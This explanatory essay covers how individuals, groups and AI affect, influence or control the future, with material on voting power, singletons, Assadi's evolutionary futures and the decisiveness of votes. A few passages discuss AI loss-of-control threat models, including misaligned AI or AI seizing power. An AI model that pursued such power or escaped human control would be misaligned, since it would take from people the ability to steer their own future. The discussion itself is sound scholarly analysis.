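# How individuals and small actors influence the future when no one controls it

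## What is the difference between affecting, influencing and controlling the future?

Researchers in several fields have studied how far a person, a small group or a small state can change the course of events without directing the world as a whole. Political scientists have treated this as a question about power, game theorists as one about strategies and votes, and moral philosophers as one about what people owe to those who come later. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently. They all use the same few words in different senses, and much of the argument over whether one person "matters" depends on the difference between having an effect, having influence and having control. Nearly everyone affects the future, but influence is less common, and control of anything large is rare.

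### Three definitions

An effect is any difference a choice makes to what happens, foreseen or not. A choice between two acts a and b has an effect if, for some outcome o,

P(o | a) ≠ P(o | b),

where P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. This condition is very easy to meet. A driver who leaves home a minute late alters the order of the cars at every junction on the way, and so perhaps which of them collide. But the driver cannot tell whether the delay makes a collision more likely or less, and so cannot use it to make the roads safer.

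Influence is the ability to make outcomes more likely to go as one wants, by choosing on what one can foresee. One way to measure it is to compare the agent's considered choice with a random one. If u is the value of an outcome by the agent's own aims, then

influence = E[u | the act that looks best on the agent's information] − E[u | an act picked at random],

where E stands for the expected value. The late driver's influence over other people's collisions is about zero, since no departure time looks better than any other. The measure does have a soft spot, which is that "at random" depends on how one lists the acts. Someone who counts ten ways of staying at home and one way of going out gets a different baseline from someone who counts one of each. With a yes-or-no vote the difficulty hardly arises.

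Control is the ability to secure a chosen outcome whatever others do. An agent controls whether the outcome falls within some set X if

there is a strategy s such that, for every strategy t of the others, s and t together lead to an outcome in X.

Game theorists call this alpha-effectivity. The condition is demanding because the agent must choose s without knowing t. A weaker condition, beta-effectivity, requires only that for each t the agent has some reply that leads to X. A player of rock-paper-scissors has a winning reply to every move but no move that is sure to win. Neither condition involves probabilities. An agent that would succeed in 99 cases out of 100 still lacks control if the others have a way of stopping it, even one they would almost never use.

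### A committee of five

Suppose Ann sits on a committee of five that decides by majority whether to adopt a proposal. The other four members vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, so their votes can fall in 16 equally likely ways. Ann's vote is decisive, meaning that it changes the result, only when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways, so the probability that her vote is decisive is 6/16, or 37.5%.

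The British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who began the scientific study of voting power in the 1940s, arrived at this measure in a different way (Felsenthal and Machover 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). He started from r, the probability that a voter ends up on the winning side. Ann does so whenever at least two of the other four vote as she does, so her r is 11/16. This overstates her power, because a member whose vote never affected the result would still be on the winning side half the time. Penrose therefore took 2r − 1 as the measure of voting power, which for Ann is again 6/16. The measure is 0 for a voter who can never change the result and 1 for a dictator.

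Felsenthal and Machover also put a price on a vote, using a thought experiment that closely fits the definition of influence. Someone will gain £1 million if the proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. If Ann votes at random, the proposal passes half the time and the expected payoff is zero. If she is certain to vote yes, the chance of passage rises to 11/16 and the expected payoff to £375,000, so her vote is worth up to £375,000 to this person.

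The same arithmetic shows how influence depends on knowledge. Suppose Ann herself has £1 million at stake but is unsure which result would bring the gain and which the loss. If her judgement is right 60% of the time, her influence falls from £375,000 to £75,000. If she has no idea, it falls to zero. If she is wrong more often than right, she would do better to toss a coin. In all these cases her vote is decisive as often as before, so her effect on the result has not changed.

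Ann controls only her own ballot. If three of the others vote no, the proposal fails whatever she does, so she lacks even the weaker power of always getting the result she wants when she knows how the others will vote. Three members who bound themselves to vote together would have control, as would the chair of a different committee whose rules let the chair decide alone. That chair would be decisive with probability 1 and the other four members with probability 0, even if they still voted. The chair would have complete control of the vote even without knowing which decision would turn out well, but would then have no influence over what the chair cares about.

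The total amount of influence in a group depends on how the group makes decisions, so one person in eight billion doesn't necessarily have one eight-billionth of a fixed total. In the five-member committee, the members' probabilities of being decisive add up to 1.875 under majority rule, but to 1 under a dictator. Felsenthal and Machover compare two rules for a committee of three. If a proposal needs all three votes, each member is decisive a quarter of the time; if it needs two, each is decisive half the time. Majority rule therefore doubles each member's influence, although each still has a third of the total. A prize that the winners share does add up to a fixed sum, and Felsenthal and Machover trace decades of confusion in the study of voting to economists and political scientists who did not distinguish influence from a share of such a prize.

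All these figures assume that a member's colleagues vote as if by tossing coins, so they measure only the influence that the voting rule gives a member. Actual influence also depends on diplomacy, on how far members' preferences differ and on how strongly they hold them. Ann would decide every vote if her four colleagues always split evenly, and none if they always agreed. Results for large elections are far more sensitive to the coin-tossing assumption. The formal analysis is still good at identifying members whose votes have no influence. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. The other five members had two or four votes each, and a decision under the weighted majority rule needed twelve. Luxembourg's vote could change such a decision only if the others' votes in favour totalled exactly eleven, which was impossible because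 each of them had an even number of votes.

### Power, and getting what one wants without it

Political theorists have discussed much of this subject under the name of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl held, in one of the most quoted definitions, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Zaaiman (2007) treats this definition as typical of an earlier generation and describes a later shift from the impact of one person on another towards a general capacity to bring about effects. Zaaiman counts the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who wrote *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), among those who prepared the way for this shift. Theorists now distinguish "power over" people from "power to" do things. For example, a farmer who drains a field gains the power to grow wheat there without gaining power over anyone.

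Scholars dispute whether "power to" and "power over" are really two kinds of power. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that they are two aspects of one thing, because a person's power to do something also consists in social relations. Votes support her view fairly well, since the power to carry a motion against opposition is the power to override the opponents. Even the farmer relies on neighbours who respect the boundary. The philosopher Peter Morriss defended the distinction in reply, and *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) returns to their exchange. Whichever view is right, the distinction seems worth keeping for people who command no one. They may still be able to write a book or found a school, and a survey limited to people who give orders would miss this.

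Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what a person could bring about if certain conditions held, from ableness, which is what the person can bring about as things are. Savings and a seat on a board are examples of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls flexible influence. They give their holder considerable ability, and the holder can decide later how to use it.

The political scientist Keith Dowding calls "power to" outcome power and "power over" social power. Outcome power is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, and social power is the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentives. His more original contribution concerns people who get what they want through luck, without using either kind of power. He adopted the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. In *Power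 and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) illustrate Barry's idea by comparing Mexico with Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Similarly, a committee member who happens to agree with four like-minded colleagues is always on the winning side, even though that member's vote never decides the outcome.

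Dowding called some groups systematically lucky because the way society works brings them what they want without any action on their part. His main example is owners of capital, whose interests governments protect for their own electoral reasons. His proposed test of whether a group is powerful or merely lucky is whether it can respond when someone challenges its interests.

Lukes and Haglund reject the example. They argue that owners of capital constrain politicians just by going about their business, because a government's electoral prospects depend on how those owners behave. They add that if political outcomes match a group's interests for generations, the match can hardly be chance, and that the Scandinavian countries' different record on income distribution and welfare shows how much of it is a political choice. This objection counts against the word "luck", although Dowding had said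 that he meant something closer to fortune or destiny than to chance. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between luck and power for individuals. A small investor who moves her savings abroad does not change the government's prospects, and she gets the policy she likes whether or not she moves them. But investors together clearly do affect policy. Dowding makes both points in the title of a later reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*.

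Satisfaction with how the world is going is poor evidence of influence over it. People who happen to want what is already happening will get what they want while it continues, but if events change direction, they may find that they had no way to change them back.

### Holding a target and setting one

Game theorists define control so strictly that hardly anyone has it over anything involving other people. People also use two looser definitions, which differ on what someone must do to be in control.

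The older account comes from engineering and cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. In this account, control means holding a quantity near a target despite disturbances. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Sunlight through the window also warms the room, but it does not adjust to the room's temperature, so it affects the temperature without controlling it. A regulator also needs enough capacity for the disturbances it meets, a requirement that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety; for example, a heater that copes with an ordinary winter loses control of the room's temperature in a blizzard.

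Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find this too narrow. Much writing about humans losing control to AI, they note, does not define what humans would lose. They propose that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A thermostat lacks control in this sense because someone else chose its temperature. They exclude goals that come about without any action, so nobody controls the sunrise, and goals reached only by chance, so a lottery winner did not control the draw. These exclusions cover much of what Barry and Dowding call luck. Besides setting and revising goals, an agent needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with the obstacles it meets, and subordinates whose goals do not conflict with its own. They leave the required degree of reliability to the context, and they regard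 absolute control as impossible for anyone.

The two accounts have different implications for a person who directs nothing large. By the thermostat standard, a warehouse clerk who keeps stocks at the level head office has fixed controls the stocks, even if she has no say in what the level should be. She does not control the global climate or the drift of politics, because she cannot counteract the disturbances, however well she can measure them. By this standard, an ordinary life would contain plenty of control over small quantities, much of it used to meet other people's targets.

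Chin and colleagues say we have to ask who is in control and at what level. In their example, a delivery company sets the routes and relies on bonuses and penalties, but it cannot steer each lorry from moment to moment. The driver decides how to drive and, more importantly, has her own reasons for taking the job. Both can be in control, but of different goals. If the driver steals the load, she is still in control but the company has lost control. Several parties can also lose control at once without anyone else gaining it. Someone with no power over other people can therefore be fully in control of the goals that make up her own life, if she can choose them, revise them and usually reach them.

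Chin and colleagues apply the same definition to groups, including humanity. Humanity has no central authority or explicit list of aims, yet by their account it noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and brought about a gradual recovery. No single person or state secured that result. If they are right, humanity can control something without a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

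The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, would not accept this view of control. They hold that an outsider can only disturb a social system, never control it, and they recommend working with the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing a system and shaping the conditions under which it runs, are very close to their own idea of control. That seems fair where the goal is explicit, as with the ozone layer. It is less convincing where an observer infers the goal from a group's behaviour, which Chin and colleagues also allow, though they admit such inferences are rather subjective. An observer who infers humanity's goals from what humanity ends up doing will nearly always conclude that humanity is in control, even when hardly anyone wanted the result.

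## Must someone be in charge for the future to be chosen?

Farming spread over most of the world, although hardly anyone would have chosen it, because early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger. When their growing populations led them to fight hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after several thousand years nearly everyone was a farmer. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Guive Assadi replies in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided to make it.

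Assadi calls a future of this kind evolutionary, meaning that competition between actors pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A future counts as evolutionary if it differs greatly, and for a long time, from the one the dominant actors would have picked if they had been able to decide beforehand. A compromise that leaves every party half satisfied still counts as chosen, because the parties could have agreed to it. Competition set up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary either. By this definition, an evolutionary future can be good or bad.

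Many families must have decided for themselves to plant crops as farming spread, but nobody could choose the overall result. A band that foresaw everything and refused to farm would have lost its land without slowing the change. Its members would have had some say over their own lives but almost no influence over where humanity was going.

### The case for a single director

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent life but gradually eliminates everything people care about. In one scenario, which Assadi also discusses, digital minds compete for work and lose whatever does not help them do it, perhaps including conscious experience. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to assume either that evolution tends towards such outcomes or that it doesn't. If it does, he argues, intelligent life can escape them only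 by taking control of its own evolution and changing what competition rewards, and that would require a singleton.

How much this demands depends on what counts as a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as having the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to hold the same basic values. He would even count a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, provided that it spread to everyone and coordinated all of world society.

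Because this definition is so wide, the claim that only a singleton can control competition is less alarming but also less informative. Bostrom writes that the trait all singletons have in common is the ability to solve global coordination problems, so saying that such a problem requires a singleton is close to saying that it requires the ability to solve it. Readers who picture a ruler will conclude more than the argument supports.

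The blogger Scott Alexander argues in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) that human values can survive only under a "Gardener" who rules the universe and optimises for them. Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, is his name for uncoordinated competition. Whoever gives up something valuable for a competitive edge gets ahead, and the others must follow or drop out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen scenarios in the essay. In one, a group of fishers would all gain if everyone used a filter, but they cannot punish those who profit by going without. In another, rats compete for food until the only survivors are those that do nothing except compete and consume. Alexander admits that perfect coordination from above is also dangerous, because "you risk Stalin".

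The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses these passages in a series of essays on control and AI, points out that Alexander's story leaves empirical questions open, including how uncompetitive goodness is and how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than ours. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objects in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. That is plausible for the fishers, because a few who will give up a day's catch to confront a cheat may be enough to make cheating unprofitable. Rival states are a harder case, because confronting a cheat may mean war.

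Bostrom takes the danger of a bad singleton seriously. When a state ruins its economy, other states overtake it, its people can emigrate, and foreign technology and examples can help it recover. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable.

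Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form, because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might also collapse, and even if it lasted a million years, he notes, that would be only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

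People have been too sure before that someone must be in charge. Ben Garfinkel's *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* quotes a 1951 forecast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation back in barbarism, or a single government holding all the major weapons of war. It ended with none of these. His forecast concerned survival more than whether people could choose their future, but he too concluded that the world must unite under one authority or face disaster.

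### Coordination and defence without a director

Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. Only the first, a world government, would put anyone in charge. It could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that few people want. With strong multilateral coordination, a group of states or other actors could agree to refrain from such practices and ensure that the agreement held. With a strong defensive advantage, a group could ignore its competitors and still decide what happened in its own territory.

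Assadi's best small example of multilateral coordination comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, spaced so that they didn't interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots over the year. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves. Without a Gardener, they solved much the same problem that the fishers in Alexander's essay fail to solve.

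States also sometimes coordinate without a world government, and Assadi cites the campaign to protect the ozone layer. But that campaign asked states to give up one group of chemicals. Preventing an evolutionary future could mean permanently giving up whatever brings a large advantage in wealth or war. The ozone treaty doesn't show that coordination would hold under that much pressure.

Even perfectly rational states can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all. Each may know things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later.

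Technology might ease both difficulties. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors, large deposits that a state would forfeit if it broke a treaty, and robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. He also gives a good reason for doubt, a 2015 programming contest that asked for software inspectors might use to check that an object really was a nuclear weapon before a state got credit for dismantling it. Contestants had to hide a way to cheat in code that looked sound, and the winning program would accept an object that contained very little fissile material. Rivals who build a treaty robot together would have to rule out such tricks.

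The line between strong coordination and world government is blurry. Under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, the United States could arguably be called either one state or many, and a worldwide confederation on similar terms would be just as hard to classify.

A strong defensive advantage can protect groups from competition without anyone having to agree on anything. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the hunter-gatherers there faced no competition from farmers and could go on living as they liked. Something similar may happen in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Groups with unusual values might compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and only then live by those values. This plan assumes that they can keep up with their rivals in the meantime, which is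 a version of the strategy-stealing assumption.

Under this condition, "humanity's future" would be a collection of local futures. A secure border also doesn't stop competition within it. An island of rival clans could repeat the history of farming on a small scale, so each group would still need some way of choosing for itself.

### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

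The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three probabilities. The first is the probability that there is no world government. The second is the probability that there is no strong coordination, given that there is no world government. The third is the probability that there is no strong defensive advantage, given that there is neither a world government nor strong coordination.

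The bar means "given that". Assadi leaves readers to supply their own numbers. If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The true probability could be higher, because an evolutionary future remains possible even when one of the conditions holds. For example, a world government might neglect its opportunity or collapse.

The formula is mainly useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. A person who gives even odds on each of the first two factors can get the bound below 1% only by being more than 96% sure that defence will prevail if both world government and strong coordination fail. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. If mistrust between great powers prevents a world government, it will probably hinder coordination too. Changing the middle factor from 0.5 to 0.8 to reflect this raises the bound to 20%.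 The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or that AI seizes power first. If that chance is 10%, the original 12.5% falls to 11.25%.

The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi states this outright when he derives the bound, though elsewhere he says more cautiously that it is difficult to see how humanity could avoid one. Anyone who doubts the assumption can use a weaker version:

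P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(evolutionary future | none of the conditions) × P(none of the conditions).

If there is a 12.5% chance that none of the conditions holds, and a 60% chance that competition would then lead to a future almost no one would have chosen, the bound is their product, 7.5%.

This doubt is reasonable because competition might lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi himself observes that most people alive today are wealthy, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone before them. This happened without a world government, and many people in 1700 would probably have wanted it.

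Competition can also be too weak to decide much. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and still survive. Religions and constitutions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. If resources are limited, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push it back to subsistence, where people have little to spare for anything except survival. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to weed out the institutions that suit it badly, but competition would have time to do so if technology stagnated.

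Both replies concern a distant future, so the premise is much more convincing for the next hundred thousand years than for the next century. Coordination can also be partial, though the premise treats it as something the world either has or lacks. States could agree to ban a few dangerous practices and compete freely over everything else. Such a world might fail all three of Assadi's tests even though its people had chosen some of its most important features.

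### Many people steering at once

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask what it would take for people to choose the future. In their account of history, physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to culture, and none of them could foresee its successor. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale, as when they plan a building or a vaccination campaign. Some people have tried to shape the world on a larger scale, for instance by framing the US constitution, abolishing slavery or founding the United Nations. Several of these efforts had considerable success, but all had important consequences that nobody expected.

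Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term deliberate steering for effort that serves large-scale preferences and is farsighted enough to anticipate the forces that will shape the world next. For steering to become the dominant force, a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition would have to understand how new forces arise and how to shape them, care a good deal about long-term consequences, and be able to coordinate on what it thinks is good. Humanity has a little of each, but far less than it would need. If steering ever became strong enough to decide which new forces could emerge, those doing it could keep it dominant, perhaps forever. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this the Choice Transition, and their best guess is that it is very likely to happen at some point, for someone.

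None of the requirements depends on having a single chooser. Many people with different preferences could meet them if they were good at foreseeing trouble and agreeing to avoid it. They could still make most of their decisions separately. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate could meet the requirements. Its factions would still disagree, but they would no longer drift into outcomes that none of them wanted.

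Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also point out that a singleton might not care about the long run. A world dictator who thought only about surviving the next coup would leave the distant future as unchosen as the first farmers did. So a single director is not enough, and if they are right about coalitions, it is not necessary either. They accept that a coalition faces extra difficulties, since its members want different things and each has to anticipate what the others will do.

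The blogger Elias Schmied, commenting on the essay, thinks it understates how hard lasting control would be. He argues that nearly all the earlier forces were forms of competition, so lasting steering would have to control every kind of competition for ever, including competition within the steering process. Learning may be a problem too, because people learn by trying things and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wanted to improve at anything would leave room for blind selection. The objection is serious, but it applies to a world government as much as to a coalition, because officials compete for promotion and factions for office. It suggests that a society would have to keep working to choose its future, even if it had once done so well.

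AI could make the future easier or harder to choose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect it to improve foresight and make bargaining easier, for example by having AI assistants negotiate on behalf of many people and bring back agreements for them to approve. AI could also concentrate power, which would make coordination simpler because fewer people would have to agree. Or competition between AI-run businesses, without the consciences that now restrain human owners and employees, could leave less room for any aim other than efficiency and growth. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some of the best outcomes might come from a broad coalition that acted before any single actor could take control, but they doubt this is feasible today.

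Later generations might not welcome a future that others chose for them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that if one age could make its descendants whatever it wanted, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. A choice that led to lock-in would give one generation enormous influence at the expense of all the others.

### Did anyone have control to lose?

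Writers on AI risk increasingly describe the danger as humanity "losing control of its future". Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, objects to the phrase in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* (misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended). In his view, humanity has never had the control that such AI would supposedly take away. No one decided that farming would replace foraging, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. Nor did anyone choose the transition to the modern world in any meaningful sense. As long as competition is strong or societies drift substantially at random, he argues, no generation gets to choose the future, although a group such as the early Christians may have a lasting influence on it.

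Garfinkel suggests that people who fear a loss of control may really have one of three other worries. Even the most powerful people might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating strongly. Any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. He compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed because of politics rather than the technology's design.

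Several people replied to him. One suggested that misaligned AI might take away humanity's potential to control its future, which humanity could lose even if it had never had control. Another made the stronger claim that if AI is going to take control one way or the other, shaping that change is humanity's first and last opportunity. This commenter accepted that the stronger claim was less likely to be true, but thought it important enough that most work on AI risk could be a bet that it is.

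A third commenter wrote that AI makes possible futures that people today would endorse much less than those later humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel agreed, and added that the same had been true of farming from the standpoint of hunter-gatherers. He thought the AI revolution could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by theirs. But he argued that whether an outcome is worse is a separate question from whether people have less freedom to choose it.

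The thread also includes a passage from the economist Robin Hanson, who sees no reason for people worried about changing values to focus on AI. He thinks human culture is so flexible that values could change enormously without AI, and that the first AIs to replace people will fill much the same roles in human society. Garfinkel replied that human biology creates strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share them. He seems right, because although human cultures have differed a great deal, all of them have consisted of people who get hungry and raise children.

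A commenter also disagreed with Garfinkel about the power of culture, pointing out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where climate and crops are more similar. Garfinkel granted that such cultural differences can matter a lot and last a long time, but he gave more weight to technology and economics over longer periods. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and he guessed that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. Nobody can check this guess very precisely, but it could be true even if culture is important.

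Garfinkel is surely right that humanity has no control to lose on the strict definition. On the looser definition that Chin and colleagues prefer, humanity controlled at least the fate of the ozone layer, and it could lose that kind of control. It could also lose influence, as in Garfinkel's example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. He writes that these people may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives. "Loss of influence" would describe most of these worries more accurately than "loss of control".

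Other writers see history as a story of growing agency. Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1* describes early humans as living at the mercy of nature, eating whatever they could find and, until about ten thousand years ago, having no source of power except their own muscles. People can undoubtedly do far more now, but they haven't gained nearly as much say over how the future turns out. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe that a world with nuclear weapons and climate change does not look much like what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

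### What happens when a ruler dies

The appeal of putting one person in charge depends on how well leaders can steer. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested part of this by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. Leaders often lose power because the economy is bad, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading. Jones and Olken found 57 deaths since the Second World War with suitable data and compared each country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

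Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, around a leader's death. They could not just average the changes, because some leaders are better than their successors and some are worse, so the average could be zero even if leaders mattered enormously. They found that growth did change by more than usual, and estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in the quality of a leader changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which would make an economy roughly 15% larger or smaller after ten years.

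The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where the leader faced few constraints. Jones and Olken found no clear effect of a leader's death on growth in democracies. One of their autocratic cases is Mozambique, where the economy shrank under Samora Machel and grew under Joaquim Chissano, who took over after Machel died in a plane crash in 1986.

Mozambique also shows why these results are weak evidence that autocrats get the future they want. Machel certainly did not aim to shrink the economy. The study measures a leader's effect on growth, which can be large even if the leader has very little influence over its direction. Five years of growth figures are also weak evidence about the course of centuries. Autocrats have to keep the support of generals, officials and police, any of whom might prefer someone else. A world dictator would have no foreign rivals but would still need these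 people's support.

The democratic result is harder to interpret. With so few deaths, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a president or prime minister may matter for war or civil rights without changing growth. But if a democracy's economy really does grow at much the same rate after its leader dies, its growth must depend on parties, legislatures, central banks and voters, or on forces that none of them chose, and we cannot tell which from the growth figures.

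## How much does one person's vote, purchase or job change?

If voters help decide a democracy's course, each voter has a part in it, but that part is hard to see in a country of millions. Hardly any large election has been decided by a single vote. Shoppers and employees are in a similar position, since a shop will reorder whether or not one customer comes in, and a firm can usually hire someone else. Each voter, shopper or employee has a small chance of changing something fairly large, and the size of that chance depends on the election, supply chain or labour market involved.

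### The chance that one vote decides an election

Counting cases was enough for a committee of five. For a large election, statisticians start from a forecast, which gives a probability for every share of the vote a candidate might receive. Let f be the probability density of that forecast at a share of one half, so that f is high when a near-tie is likely. With N voters, the possible shares lie 1/N apart, and the chance that the others split evenly is therefore

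P(decisive) ≈ f/N.

Suppose a million people vote, and the forecast for one candidate's share is a normal curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then f, the curve's height at 50%, is 1/(0.02 × √(2π)), or about 20, so a vote has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being decisive. As the expected result moves away from a tie, the chance falls slowly at first and then very fast.

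| Expected share | f | Chance that one vote in a million is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 52% | 12 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 54% | 2.7 | 1 in 370,000 |
| 56% | 0.22 | 1 in 4.5 million |

These chances apply to someone choosing between the two candidates. Someone choosing between voting and staying at home has half as much effect. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, the philosopher Barnett (2020) points out that a vote that breaks a tie only raises the candidate's chance of winning from one half to one, because the candidate might have won the tie anyway on a coin toss.

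A chance of 1 in 100,000 sounds negligible, and for a selfish voter it is. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each person, a voter's own expected gain from going to the polls is a tenth of a cent. But the other 999,999 people gain too. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan showed what follows for voters who care about everyone. If b is the average benefit per person, and N people both vote and live with the result, then

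expected public benefit of voting = ½ × (f/N) × (b × N) = ½ × f × b.

The size of the electorate cancels out. In the example, the benefit is ½ × 20 × $100, or $1,000. It would be the same in a country a hundred times larger, because the chance would be a hundred times smaller and the total at stake a hundred times greater. This holds only if f doesn't shrink as electorates grow, so forecasts for large countries must be about as uncertain, in percentage points, as forecasts for small ones.

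The assumption of $100 a head is plausible. Barnett notes that the US government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 a year to each citizen. It is harder for a voter to know which candidate would do this. As with Ann on the committee, being right only 60% of the time cuts the $1,000 to $200.

### Estimates for real elections

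The Electoral College elects the American president, and in nearly every state the candidate with the most votes wins all the state's electoral votes. One vote decides the election only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and the winner needs its electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance of this in 2008 from polls taken a week before the election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be needed to win by the chance of a tie there if they were. A vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and the national average was 1 in 60 million.

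Later estimates for the closest states are higher. Just before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016), working with the forecaster Pierre-Antoine Kremp, estimated the chance at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and below 1 in a billion in some one-sided states. Gelman considered the one-in-a-million figures fairly solid but called those around one in a billion speculative. For one very safe area, 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important* reports a modelled chance of 1 in 100 trillion and treats it as zero.

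In Nate Silver's 40,000 simulations of the 2024 presidential election, one extra percentage point in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency from 47.7% to 49.6%. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) uses Silver's forecast to estimate that a Pennsylvania vote had a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was about 1 in 6 million for a typical swing-state vote and roughly 1 in 28 million for a random American one. A week before the election, with the race still close, Eric Neyman's own estimate for Pennsylvania had risen to about 1 in a million.

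Neyman was partly answering people who thought the chance was far higher. Nobody knew before the 2020 election that it would be so close, or in which states, so Joe Biden's winning margin of 42,918 votes across three states doesn't mean that each swing-state vote had about a 1 in 43,000 chance of mattering. Someone who knew in August 2016 that that year's election would be very close, and who followed a leading forecast, would have knocked on doors in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

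### Why some calculations give almost zero

The political philosopher Jason Brennan once calculated a far lower value for a single vote. He imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, as in the US in 2004, and a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion. Each voter independently had a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The expected value of one more vote was $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, thousands of orders of magnitude less than a penny.

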